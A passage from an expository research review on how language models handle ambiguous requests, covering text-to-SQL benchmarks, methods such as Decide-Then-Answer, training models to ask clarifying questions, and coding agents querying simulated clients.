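Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on themes more than details, and on claims that recur across several tokens. Repeated references to "countries" are therefore better evidence of an implied task than a single description that states a precise rule. The rule behind 3x OR 3 or a grid puzzle is all detail, so it would be much harder to recover this way.

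Another objection is that a verbalizer may reconstruct the nearby text and comment on that, without reporting anything else about the model's state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that makes this less likely, using 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, although it never appeared in the models' own output. A guessed task is similar in that the prompt doesn't state it, but these models were specially trained on their secret, while a guess about Nairobi may be much harder to detect.

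Even an accurate description may not show what would change the guess. Bazzani and Mossing cite earlier work in which several methods of reading internal activity, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. For example, someone who wants to know whether adding "Lima: South America" to the Nairobi prompt would change the answer from Kenya to Africa can find out more reliably by running the edited prompt than by reading the internal activity.

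## Database requests that leave a calculation open

A request can be entirely in words and still imply more than one task. Suppose the owner of a film rental shop asks a model for "the average rental price per day". The phrase names a quantity without saying how to calculate it. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, describe two calculations, or readings, that fit. Reading A works out each film's daily price and averages those prices. Reading B divides the average price by the average rental period. With two films, the results already differ:

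| | Price | Days | Price per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First film | $6 | 2 | $3.00 |
| Second film | $6 | 6 | $1.00 |
| Reading A | | | ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00 |
| Reading B | $6 on average | 4 on average | $6 / 4 = $1.50 |

Both readings are reasonable. A customer who rents both films pays $12 for eight days, or $1.50 a day. Reading B therefore suits an owner who wants to know how much a day of rental earns, while reading A suits an owner who is comparing the films' prices.

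The task in this example is text-to-SQL, which means turning a request into SQL, the language most databases use for queries. Researchers can ask for each reading explicitly, then use a program to run the model's query and compare the result with a known answer. This lets them measure disclosure separately from ability. In most of the cases with demonstrations or number sequences, a model that gave one answer might have been unable to find the other.

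Xu and colleagues tested two models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two from OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four used reading A for the film request. The answers from Sonnet and Luna included a note that there was a choice, but only Sonnet's also included reading B.

The same kind of choice has affected published research. An influential study of public debt averaged economic growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a country with a single high-debt year counted as much as one with many. Critics later corrected the data and counted each year equally, and together these changes raised the estimate of growth in high-debt countries from −0.1% to 2.2% a year.

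### One open request and two specific ones

Each of Xu and colleagues' tests consists of three requests that differ only in the phrase that matters:

| Request | Phrase that differs | Readings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "average rental price per day" | A and B |
| Specific to A | "the average of each film's daily price" | A |
| Specific to B | "average price divided by average duration" | B |

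The same prompt accompanies all three. It instructs the model to write a query and briefly note any important assumption that neither the request nor the background material settles. The model should also write a query for any other reading the request supports, without inventing alternatives. It can return a main query and up to two others.

Comparing the three responses separates three kinds of failure:

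- Failure to compute: the model gets a specific request wrong.
- Failure to report: the model leaves a reading out of its response to the open request, although it calculates that reading correctly when the request is specific.
- False alarm: the model offers the other reading, or calls the choice open, when the request is specific.

Running the queries shows whether the numbers are right. A fifth model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether each explanation said that the choice of calculation was open. This is a stricter standard than disclosure, because "I averaged each film's daily price" discloses the guessed task but doesn't say that the choice was open. However, the prompt had asked the models to point out unsettled assumptions, and they would probably do so less often for a user who sent only the request.

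### Building the 204 tests

The choices came from models' failures on BIRD and Spider, two benchmarks that pair each question with one reference query. Xu and colleagues wrote software that describes a query exactly in words. If a model failed the original question but succeeded when given the exact description of its reference query, the question's wording had caused the failure, sometimes by leaving a choice open. The researchers collected 110 choices from these failures. The wording left 57 of them open and settled the other 53.

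A program then generated new queries on 12 databases. For each query, Opus proposed changing one step to produce the second reading, and wrote the three requests from a list of what they had to share. The software checked that the two readings gave different results. Opus and Sonnet reviewed every set. Both had to confirm that each specific request fitted only its own reading, and at least one had to confirm that the open request fitted both.

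Two of the authors then reviewed the 307 sets that passed, without seeing how the models had answered, and kept 232. They rejected all 17 sets about whether "between" two dates includes the end dates, for example, because SQL and almost all of the benchmark queries include them. Finally, they removed types of choice on which fewer than 1% of benchmark queries take the less common reading. That left 204 sets:

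| Choice | Example | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| Level of averaging | Average over films, or average price over average days | 61 |
| Unit of counting | 297 attendance entries, or 30 different members | 47 |
| Cutoff | With 3.98 as the cutoff, does an invoice of 3.98 count? | 42 |
| Missing values | Keep or drop players with no recorded country of death | 29 |
| Ties | Exactly ten films, or all 72 that match or beat tenth place | 24 |
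| Negation | Invoices with no payment, or with some entry that isn't a payment | 1 |

The authors' judgement did not create the results, since the models looked slightly worse without their review. The choice of writer doesn't seem to matter much either, since no model's rate of returning both readings changed significantly when GPT-6 Sol rewrote the open requests in 60 sets. However, no analyst wrote any of these requests, and many are more careful than an ordinary question, specifying, for instance, that the figures should not be rounded. The tests show what models do when a request leaves one choice open, but not how often people's requests do so.

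### How often the models reported the choice

| Measure | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Specific requests answered correctly | 80% to 98% |
| Both readings returned, in sets where the model could compute both | 15% to 58% |
| Choice named, in all sets | 38% to 70% |
| Missed readings that the model computed when asked | 72% to 94% |
| Stated reading matched the query | 99% to 100% |

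In sets where the model could compute both readings, Sonnet returned both 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Haiku 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. Most of the missing readings were ones the model could compute but did not report. The most common outcome for Haiku and Luna was a silent choice, in which the model could compute both readings but gave only one and did not mention the choice.

Models often named the choice without giving both answers. In sets where a model named the choice and could compute both readings, it still returned only one 10% to 65% of the time, with Luna doing so most often. An owner who reads that the daily price "could be averaged in two ways" knows there is a second answer, but has to ask for it to learn whether the difference is large.

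The models rarely raised false alarms. When the request was specific, no model offered the other reading, and each model called the settled choice open in at most one of 204 responses. Models didn't have to stay silent on the open requests to avoid false alarms, since Sonnet did much better than Luna on those requests without raising noticeably more false alarms. Models raised other possible choices, which the tests didn't cover, in 4 to 20 of 204 responses. Asking for explanations had little effect on accuracy.

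When a model said how it had interpreted a request, its description almost always matched the SQL it wrote. As with the grid puzzles, the model gave its answer and explanation in the same reply, which makes a match easier. The match is still useful to someone who can't read SQL. It also means the main problem here differs from the one with text rules and fictional shoppers, where models often couldn't describe what they were doing.

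The rates behind these averages differ widely by type of choice. Sonnet returned both readings for 68% of the sets about the level of averaging, 43% of those about counting and one of 22 about ties. Xu and colleagues point out that ties and counting units depend on SQL details that the request never mentions. Results were much better on the cutoff requests because most of them gave a value "as the cutoff" without saying "above" or "at least", which draws attention to the omission. Haiku returned both readings in 33 of the 42 cutoff and negation sets it could compute. Its overall rate was 31%, so its rate on the other types must have been below 20%.

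Asking a model to explain its answer revealed both readings of a request more often than drawing several answers without explanations. On 55 randomly chosen sets, five separate answers without explanations included both readings in at most 14 sets for any model. A single answer from Sonnet with an explanation included both in 34 sets.

A user also can't rely on a model to choose the usual reading. In these tests, when the models' main answer to a question about ties or counting matched either reading, it followed the benchmarks' usual convention 76% to 91% of the time. On BIRD's own questions about ties and counting, 90 answers matched the other reading and 37 matched the reference.

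Xu and colleagues left only one choice open in each request and scored only two readings of it. If a request has a third valid reading, a response that covers only the two scored readings is incomplete, so the true share of complete answers may be lower than reported.

### Ambiguous wording in AMBROSIA

An earlier benchmark found a similar pattern in requests whose grammar or vocabulary is ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, generated 846 databases and had people write questions about them. There are three kinds of ambiguity:

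- Scope: "What activities does each gym offer?" could ask for a list for each gym or for the activities that all gyms share.
- Attachment: in a request for screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts, the contract could apply to both groups or only to the editors.
- Vagueness: a question about who issued a savings product could refer to the bank, the branch or both.

The models were told that questions might be ambiguous and asked to write a query for each reading. The best model tested in 2024, Llama 3 70B, found 31% of the readings of ambiguous questions and answered 65% of the clear questions correctly. It found every reading for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions. These questions have about 2.3 readings each, so a model that always gave a single reading and got it right 65% of the time would find about 28% of the readings (65 / 2.3), only slightly less than Llama found. Llama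 also strongly preferred one reading of attachment questions, where a condition can apply to one group or to both. When it got at least one reading right, it applied the condition to both groups 98% of the time.

Xu and colleagues gave their four newer models 120 of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. When a model could answer every clear version of a question, it still returned all the readings only 12% to 28% of the time. The models could compute 49% to 66% of the readings they missed, a smaller share than on the calculation tests, so inability explains more of the failures on AMBROSIA.

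### What a single reference answer hides

An ordinary benchmark can't detect when a model silently chooses between two readings of a request, because it accepts only one of them. The model gets full marks if it guesses the benchmark author's reading, even without mentioning the other, and none if it chooses the other and explains it clearly.

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues looked for BIRD questions that left a choice open and whose answer changed under the other reading. They found 156, about a tenth of BIRD's development set. They also manually checked a related selection of questions and judged the other reading valid for 79 of them. Of the four models' 316 answers to these 79 questions, 80 (25%) were correct according to BIRD's references, and another 99 matched the other reading. Accepting both readings raised accuracy to 57%.

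One of these questions is "Who is the tallest superhero?" The reference returns one hero, although two are tied. Another is how many banned cards have a white border. The reference counts 258 database rows for only 89 different cards. Few people asking this would want 258, so some of the extra accuracy probably comes from correcting poor references rather than from accepting two equally good readings.

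The reference queries also follow different conventions for ties. When several items tie for an extreme value, the queries written specifically for BIRD and Spider return one row over 90% of the time. Spider also includes questions from two older datasets, about geography and restaurants, whose reference queries return one row in only 21 of 247 such cases. The same way of handling ties can therefore be right in one part of Spider and wrong in another, even for similarly worded questions.

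Open choices are only one reason models fail these benchmarks. On 100 other BIRD questions, the four models answered 49% to 74% correctly when given the original wording and 96% to 100% when given exact descriptions. Much of that gap comes from unstated requirements, such as whether to return a name or an ID number.

### Commercial assistants

Companies that sell database assistants have mostly handled ambiguous questions by stopping to ask or by giving one answer. The data company Snowflake (2024) explains that its assistant, Cortex Analyst, rejects questions it classifies as ambiguous and suggests similar ones it can answer. For example, "What was the best product last year?" is ambiguous when the database has several measures of "best". According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*, a response can contain a query or suggested questions, but not both. A sample answer begins "We interpreted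 your question as", which tells the user which task the assistant guessed but not what another reading would have given.

Databricks' assistant, Genie, relies more on the people who set it up. Databricks' *Curate an effective Genie Agent* advises them to write explicit rules for when Genie should ask for clarification, such as when a question about sales performance doesn't include a time range. People who configure Microsoft's Fabric data agent can also add definitions and custom rules. The agent rephrases the question for clarity before writing a query, but its documentation doesn't describe a separate check for ambiguity.

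Such rules work for ambiguities that someone has foreseen. A company can define "revenue" once for everyone, but it is less likely to write a rule about films tied for tenth place.

Even a capable model that is free to ask questions can stop asking too soon. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), Li, Gong and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 explore a database and question a simulated user before it submitted a query. They kept only questions that the model could answer once it had all the clarifications, so a lack of SQL skill could not explain its failures. On 171 BIRD questions, interaction raised accuracy from 22.8% to 74.3%, but the model asked about an average of only 2.6 of the 3.6 known ambiguities per question.

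The model often identified ambiguities that it didn't ask about. When Li and colleagues told it to plan its questions first, it planned 4.1 on average but asked 3.3. It tended to become confident after a few answers and skip the rest. They added software that rejected any query until the model had asked or explicitly dropped every planned question. This raised the share of ambiguities it asked about from 80.8% to 87.5%. They did not check whether the final answers mentioned any remaining assumptions.

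### Answering every reading

Since the models can usually compute the readings they leave out, Xu and colleagues designed a method that makes the system show them. It is called Decide-Then-Answer. For the film request, it works as follows:

1. One call to the model lists the readings and writes each as a complete request. If there is only one reading, a second call answers it and the process ends.
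2. If there are several, the model answers each in a separate call, up to a maximum of four.
3. The system runs the queries, drops any that fail, and merges readings that give identical results.
4. The user sees the first answer and the alternatives. For films rated G, reading A gives $0.668 a day and reading B gives $0.597.

The third step keeps the system from mentioning a choice that doesn't change the result on the current data. If no films are tied for tenth place, the system doesn't need to mention ties. The choice could still matter later if the owner saves the query and reruns it after buying more films.

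Xu and colleagues compared Decide-Then-Answer with several other methods, using Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol. "Single answer" imitates a commercial assistant that chooses one reading and states it. "Plain prompt" asks for all the readings in a single call. "Disambiguate, then parse" comes from Saparina and Lapata's *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025). One model lists the readings in words, a second adds any that are missing, and a third writes a query for each. In that paper's tests, which used smaller models, the method found every reading for 18.8% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions, compared with 0.9% for direct prompting. Leaving out the second model lowered the figure only to 16.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from listing the readings first.

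The table combines the results for Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol. Precision is the share of returned queries that were correct when the request was clear, so unnecessary alternatives lower it.

| Method | AMBROSIA: all readings found | AMBROSIA: precision | Calculation tests: both readings found | Calculation tests: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 9% | 65% | 0% | 91% |
| Plain prompt | 24% | 55% | 50% | 89% |
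| Disambiguate, then parse | 47% | 45% | 20% | 43% |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 38% | 65% | 63% | 95% |

Decide-Then-Answer found every reading of a request more often than a single answer did, by 29 percentage points on the AMBROSIA questions and 63 points on the open calculation requests, with no significant loss of precision. The 63-point gain exaggerates the improvement, because one query can't return two different results and so the single answer was bound to score zero on the calculation requests. Compared with the plain prompt, the gains were about 14 points on AMBROSIA and 13 on the calculation requests. Decide-Then-Answer needed 2.5 to 3.1 calls per request instead of one, and it still missed at least one reading for most of the ambiguous AMBROSIA questions.

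"Disambiguate, then parse" found more readings on AMBROSIA but did badly on the calculation tests, where its short restatements tended to leave out other parts of a long request. It also had no step for checking whether a request was already clear.

### Fewer turns for the user

Showing the alternatives can save the user from answering a question. Xu and colleagues simulated a user with one reading in mind who replied only if the first response didn't include it. They compared Decide-Then-Answer with a system that used the same first step but asked a clarifying question whenever that step found a choice. Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests on AMBROSIA and 41 fewer on the calculation tests. It also ended with the right answer more often.

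In the AMBROSIA simulation, only 20 of every 100 requests were ambiguous. Each request needed at most one extra turn, so at least 15 of the 35 saved turns must have been replies to questions about clear requests. The first step therefore raises more false alarms than the models did when they answered directly. It also marked some choice as open in 10% to 14% of the specific calculation requests. A false alarm inconveniences the user less when it adds a line below the answer than when the user has to reply before getting an answer.

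The saving also depends on the simulated user always recognising the intended reading. A real shop owner might not know which average to use, or might skip the alternatives and copy the first number. Xu and colleagues have not yet studied how analysts respond to a reported choice. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to give each reading with its answer in one response, which would also avoid the extra turn.

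Once a user has chosen an interpretation, the system has to apply it. Many systems rewrite the conversation as a new, self-contained question. In Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst* documentation, for example, the follow-up "What about North America?" becomes a full question about revenue growth there. Decide-Then-Answer leaves the original request unchanged and adds a sentence, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration."

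Across 363 readings and all four models, adding a sentence to the request gave the right result 80.7% of the time, about as often as the original specific requests. Two ways of rewriting the request scored 8.5 and 10.5 points lower. When a rewrite turned a right answer into a wrong one, it had usually kept the user's choice but dropped something else, most often a formula, an output column or a link between tables. A system can therefore ask the right question, get a clear reply and still introduce a silent error when it rewrites the request.

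## Ambiguous questions and training models to speak up

Questions that involve no calculation can also have more than one right answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model can answer for one film without saying which, name the film it has assumed, give both answers, or ask which film the user means.

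The task is fairly clear here, since the user wants an actor's name, but the input is missing a detail, as with the two cities called Tripoli. Results on such questions therefore apply only partly to prompts that leave the whole task open.

### Recognising ambiguity without mentioning it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models that can recognise an ambiguous question also raise the ambiguity when they answer it. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that lists the different readings of each question. The sample had 425 clear questions and 575 ambiguous ones, which averaged about 4.3 readings each. They asked ten models to answer every question and, separately, to judge whether it was ambiguous. Another model then checked each answer for a clarifying question or a refusal.

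Eight of the ten models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when the task was to judge them. When the task was to answer those questions, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of its responses, and refusals were almost as rare. Anthropic's two models asked for clarification most often.

The first figure overstates how well the models detected ambiguity, because several of them also called more than 60% of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that flagged two-thirds of all questions at random would score 67% on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% of the ambiguous ones. The dataset's labels are imperfect, so some of the questions labelled clear may have been ambiguous. Tang and colleagues prepared a cleaner version for their own tests.

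The second figure, 5%, may understate how often the models disclosed their guesses, because it measures only how often they asked a question. Su and Cardie say the models were instructed to answer directly, which could have discouraged questions. Their categories also didn't cover replies such as "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson", which disclose the guess without asking anything. Xu and colleagues' newer models noted open choices in database requests 38% to 70% of the time when the prompt invited them to.

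Su and Cardie repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages added to each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but they made clarifying questions even rarer. They also helped models recognise clear questions but not ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that models take a supporting passage as a sign that the question is answerable. A passage about the 2016 film, for instance, supports the answer "Scarlett Johansson" but can't show that the user meant that film.

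The newest of the ten models, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025 and was already old in May 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Why a model might answer anyway

Su and Cardie blame training. Developers reward responses that human raters find helpful, so if raters prefer direct answers, a model learns not to express uncertainty. Su and Cardie argue for this explanation but don't test it.

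*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes how this could happen even with careful raters. A rater who judges one turn at a time compares "Which film do you mean?" with "Scarlett Johansson". The question gets no credit because it contains no answer and the rater never sees the better answer it would have led to.

Tang and colleagues suggest instead that the model may have learned only one of the answers. A model with no information about the 1967 film, for example, can't give the answer for that film. To find out which answers a model can produce, they have it list possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and answer those questions several times. They count an answer only if the model gives it consistently. By their estimates, larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing all of them.

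This can't be the whole explanation, since the models in the database tests could compute most of the readings they left out. Feedback training doesn't always suppress requests for clarification. In 2022, text-davinci-003 often responded with requests for more context even when the examples it was given had already made the task clear. A direct test would give the same model the same ambiguous questions before and after feedback training.

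### Training models to ask

If raters undervalue questions because they judge single replies, one remedy is to judge the conversation that follows, as Zhang, Knox and Choi did in 2025. According to *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026), the method uses simulated users to continue the conversation after each candidate question and scores the question by the accuracy of the final answer. It then trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely.

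With the Jungle Book question, the calculation might go as follows:

1. One simulated user means the 1967 film and another means the 2016 film.
2. The reply "Scarlett Johansson" is right for one of the two, so it scores 50%.
3. The reply "Which film do you mean?" leads to the right answer for both, so it scores 100%.
4. The training pair therefore favours the question.

If the user had named the film, a direct answer would also score 100%, and asking would gain nothing.

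Action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), which Maximillian Chen and others also published in 2025, trains a model to decide when to ask a clarifying question. Its DPO pairs contrast asking with answering at the same turn of a conversation, and the data include both turns that need a question and turns that don't. The training doesn't measure how much each question helped, although a question like "Which year do you mean?" is more likely to get a useful reply than "Could you provide more context?"

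*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward has three parts and covers both the decision whether to ask and the question itself. In each training conversation, the model can ask up to three questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended reading.

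The first is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one. The second rewards each question for its information gain:

$$IG = \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{with the user's reply}) - \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{without it})$$

A fixed copy of the model computes these probabilities, and the reward is 0.3 times the gain. Suppose the user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. If the model asks which period the user means and the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10, and the reward is 0.33. In Li and colleagues' own example, a vaguer request for "more context" only made the user repeat the question. Such a reply would leave the probability near 0.2, so the reward would be close to zero.

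The third part is a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The main experiment used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and a set of 15,087 questions about financial reports, 16% of them ambiguous. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 example conversations, then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows how often different versions asked on 1,952 test questions, along with the average word-match score of their final answers:

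| Version | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Untrained, free to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Example conversations only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Reward for the answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Answer and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Answer and bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

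With prompting alone, the untrained model did badly. When free to choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on clear requests more often than on ambiguous ones. ACT's published score on the same dataset is 0.681, but ACT used a different base model and procedure, and Li and colleagues don't report how often it asked for clarification.

These results bear on Su and Cardie's explanation. When rewarded only for its final answer, the model rarely asked questions, although asking would often have helped. Adding the bonus raised its rate of asking on ambiguous requests from 8.7% to 76.3%. A reward that gives no credit for questions is therefore enough to keep a model from asking them. But the model also asked nothing before this reinforcement learning began, even though it had just trained on conversations about clarification. Either its earlier training had left a strong habit of answering,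 or models tend to answer rather than ask even without such a reward.

The 26% rate on clear requests leads to many unnecessary questions because most requests are clear. Out of 1,000 requests with the dataset's mix, 160 would be ambiguous and 840 clear. The model would ask about roughly 140 of the ambiguous requests and 218 of the clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. Without the information-gain reward, it would ask about 122 ambiguous requests and 140 clear ones. The model can earn up to 0.6 for a very informative question, which is more than the 0.3 penalty for asking about a clear request. This may be why the full version asks more often.

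The trained model may ask too rarely about unfamiliar questions. It asked for clarification on only 9.4% of questions from NQ Open, a general-knowledge test, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign of restraint. But NQ Open comes from Natural Questions, which is also the source of AmbigQA's questions, and Su and Cardie cite AmbigQA's finding that more than half of those questions are underspecified. If that proportion holds in the sample, the model answered most of the ambiguous ones without asking.

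Li and colleagues also retrained the model on two other datasets, with good results. All the reported figures come from single training runs, and the method has so far been tested only on models with 3 to 9 billion weights. It also needs a label for every training question and a simulated user who answers accurately. Real users may ignore a question, misunderstand it or not know the answer.

### Training models to answer and state the reading

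A model can point out an ambiguity without stopping to ask about it. Saparina and Lapata (2025) train a model to respond to an ambiguous request with up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", one interpretation applies the budget to both genres and the other applies it only to thrillers.

This method also uses reinforcement learning, but the reward depends on whether the request has one correct answer or several. It is recall (the share of correct answers found) for an ambiguous request and precision (the share of given answers that were correct) for a clear one:

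| Request | Model's answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings | One correct | 0.5 |
| Two readings | Both correct | 1 |
| Two readings | Both correct, plus three wrong | 1 |
| One reading | One correct | 1 |
| One reading | One correct, plus one wrong | 0.5 |

As the third row shows, the model is not penalized for wrong extra readings when the request is ambiguous. Only the clear examples discourage it from listing every reading it can generate. Because ambiguous examples are harder to learn from, Saparina and Lapata still repeat them until they outnumber clear ones three to one.

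The training data need only the correct answers, not written interpretations or clarifying questions. This makes the data easier to collect, since they can come from annotators who gave different answers to the same question. However, the reward does not depend on whether the stated interpretations are right, so a model could receive the full reward by giving both correct queries and attaching the wrong description to each.

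Such mismatches are less likely because the model writes each reading before its answer, and because human evaluators in Saparina and Lapata's study found that the readings were meaningful and explained the answers.

The trained model has 4 billion weights. It learned from 1,026 ambiguous and 2,380 clear database requests in AMBROSIA and, separately, from 741 ambiguous and 5,727 clear questions about short passages. On both tasks it covered more of the valid answers than the methods Saparina and Lapata compared it with. The skill also carried over to another set of database requests without further training. Saparina and Lapata mention a related 2026 project in which Puri and others train models to give several answers to questions with more than one correct answer.

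By contrast, the fine-tuning on ambiguous examples that Tamkin and colleagues tried in 2022 improved only the model's guesses.

### Coding agents with a client to ask

Answering every interpretation of a request isn't practical when each answer is a whole program. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions, but only before it started writing code.

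The researchers then ran two tests from the same point. In one, the agent built the software, which had to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answered written questions about what the client wanted, so the researchers could distinguish a failure to understand the requirements from a failure to program them.

GPT-6 Astra completed 67 of the 100 projects, Claude Opus 5 completed 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 60. The weakest model, GLM-5.3 Flash, completed 39. For two of the models, the researchers also varied the information available:

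| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking therefore helped a great deal, but recovered only 62% of the possible gain for Luna and 52% for GLM. The 5% and 6% don't show how well the models guess, though, because the acceptance tests depend on details that no agent could be expected to guess exactly, such as how to start the program and what format its output should have.

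The instructions told agents to clarify critical details, so the test measures how well they ask when told to, not whether they would ask unprompted. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client and, in a separate role, checked the client's replies. This simulated client was probably more patient and consistent than a real one.

Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, agents later described it incorrectly 2.8% to 6.4% of the time, depending on the model. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, an agent explained the requirement correctly but then wrote code that failed the tests for it.

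Agents' descriptions of the requirements still helped predict whether their code would work. Code passed the tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that agents described correctly, but for 34% to 68% of those they described incorrectly. A client could catch some of these misunderstandings by asking for a summary of the requirements before work begins.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

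OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Mowshowitz's outline of an earlier version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also lists a guideline to state assumptions. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, and the context of a conversation can override them.

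OpenAI updated its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new text tells a model to cover the possibilities when a question is ambiguous, if it can, and to ask for clarification as needed. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

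Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Model Spec has a new subsection on how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. Mowshowitz summarises part of this advice as working such information in silently or naturally when possible. This may make conversation smoother, but it can also lead a model to make choices silently. If a model remembers that a user has children and picks the 2016 film for that reason, the user sees neither the choice nor the reason.

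Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Both examples are about guessing sensibly, and a model could follow them without ever mentioning that it had guessed.

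Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

### The price of a question

How often a model should ask a clarifying question depends on the penalty for asking. Khebour and Krishnaswamy set this penalty at 0.1 points in a shopping task where a customer asks about "that jacket" while several jackets are in view. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

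If the most likely reading has probability p, answering without asking scores 2p − 1 points on average. Asking first scores 0.9, provided the reply makes the intended task clear. For the Nairobi prompt, where the country task has a probability of 0.8, guessing scores 0.6, so asking is better. If the penalty for a question were 0.5, asking would score only 0.5 and the model should guess. In general, with a penalty of c per question, asking scores higher when p is below 1 − c/2.

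Training a model to imitate good conversations can't teach this trade-off, because it penalizes an unnecessary question and a wrong answer equally. Khebour and Krishnaswamy instead have one model write both a question and an answer, and train a separate component to choose between them. This system chose the best number of questions more consistently than two standard reinforcement-learning methods. Knowing when not to ask mattered a lot, because about two-thirds of the test conversations (1,701 of 2,483) needed no question.

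The choice isn't only between asking and guessing, however. Suppose 100 people send the Nairobi prompt and 80 of them want the country. If everyone reads the response and replies when necessary, the options compare like this:

| Response | Extra turns | People left with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Kenya" | 0 | Up to 20 |
| "Do you want the country or the continent?" | 100 | 0 |
| "Kenya, if you want countries" | 20 | 0 |
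| "Kenya, or Africa if you want continents" | 0 | 0 |

For short answers like these, stating the interpretation takes users much less effort than answering a question, and adding the second answer takes even less. In the database tests, Decide-Then-Answer also took users fewer turns than a system that asked. The drawback is that the 80 people read a few words they didn't need. This matters little for one answer, but if a model adds a caveat to everything, people may stop reading caveats, including the few that matter. Xu and colleagues' models rarely raised false alarms, so models can be selective on at least some requests.

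Stating an interpretation works less well when the model responds by taking an action. A note that the assistant took "clean up" to mean "delete" is little help once the files are gone, just as a freelancer's client would not want to discover a wrong assumption after weeks of work. In such cases a wrong guess is far worse than one extra turn, so a model should ask even when it is fairly sure.

Asking first also depends on people being able to say what they want. Holter and colleagues study vague criteria, such as how "original" an essay is, and point out that users may discover which distinctions matter to them only after seeing a criterion applied. For such requests, a model may get a more useful reply by making a first attempt and stating how it interpreted the request than by asking a question.
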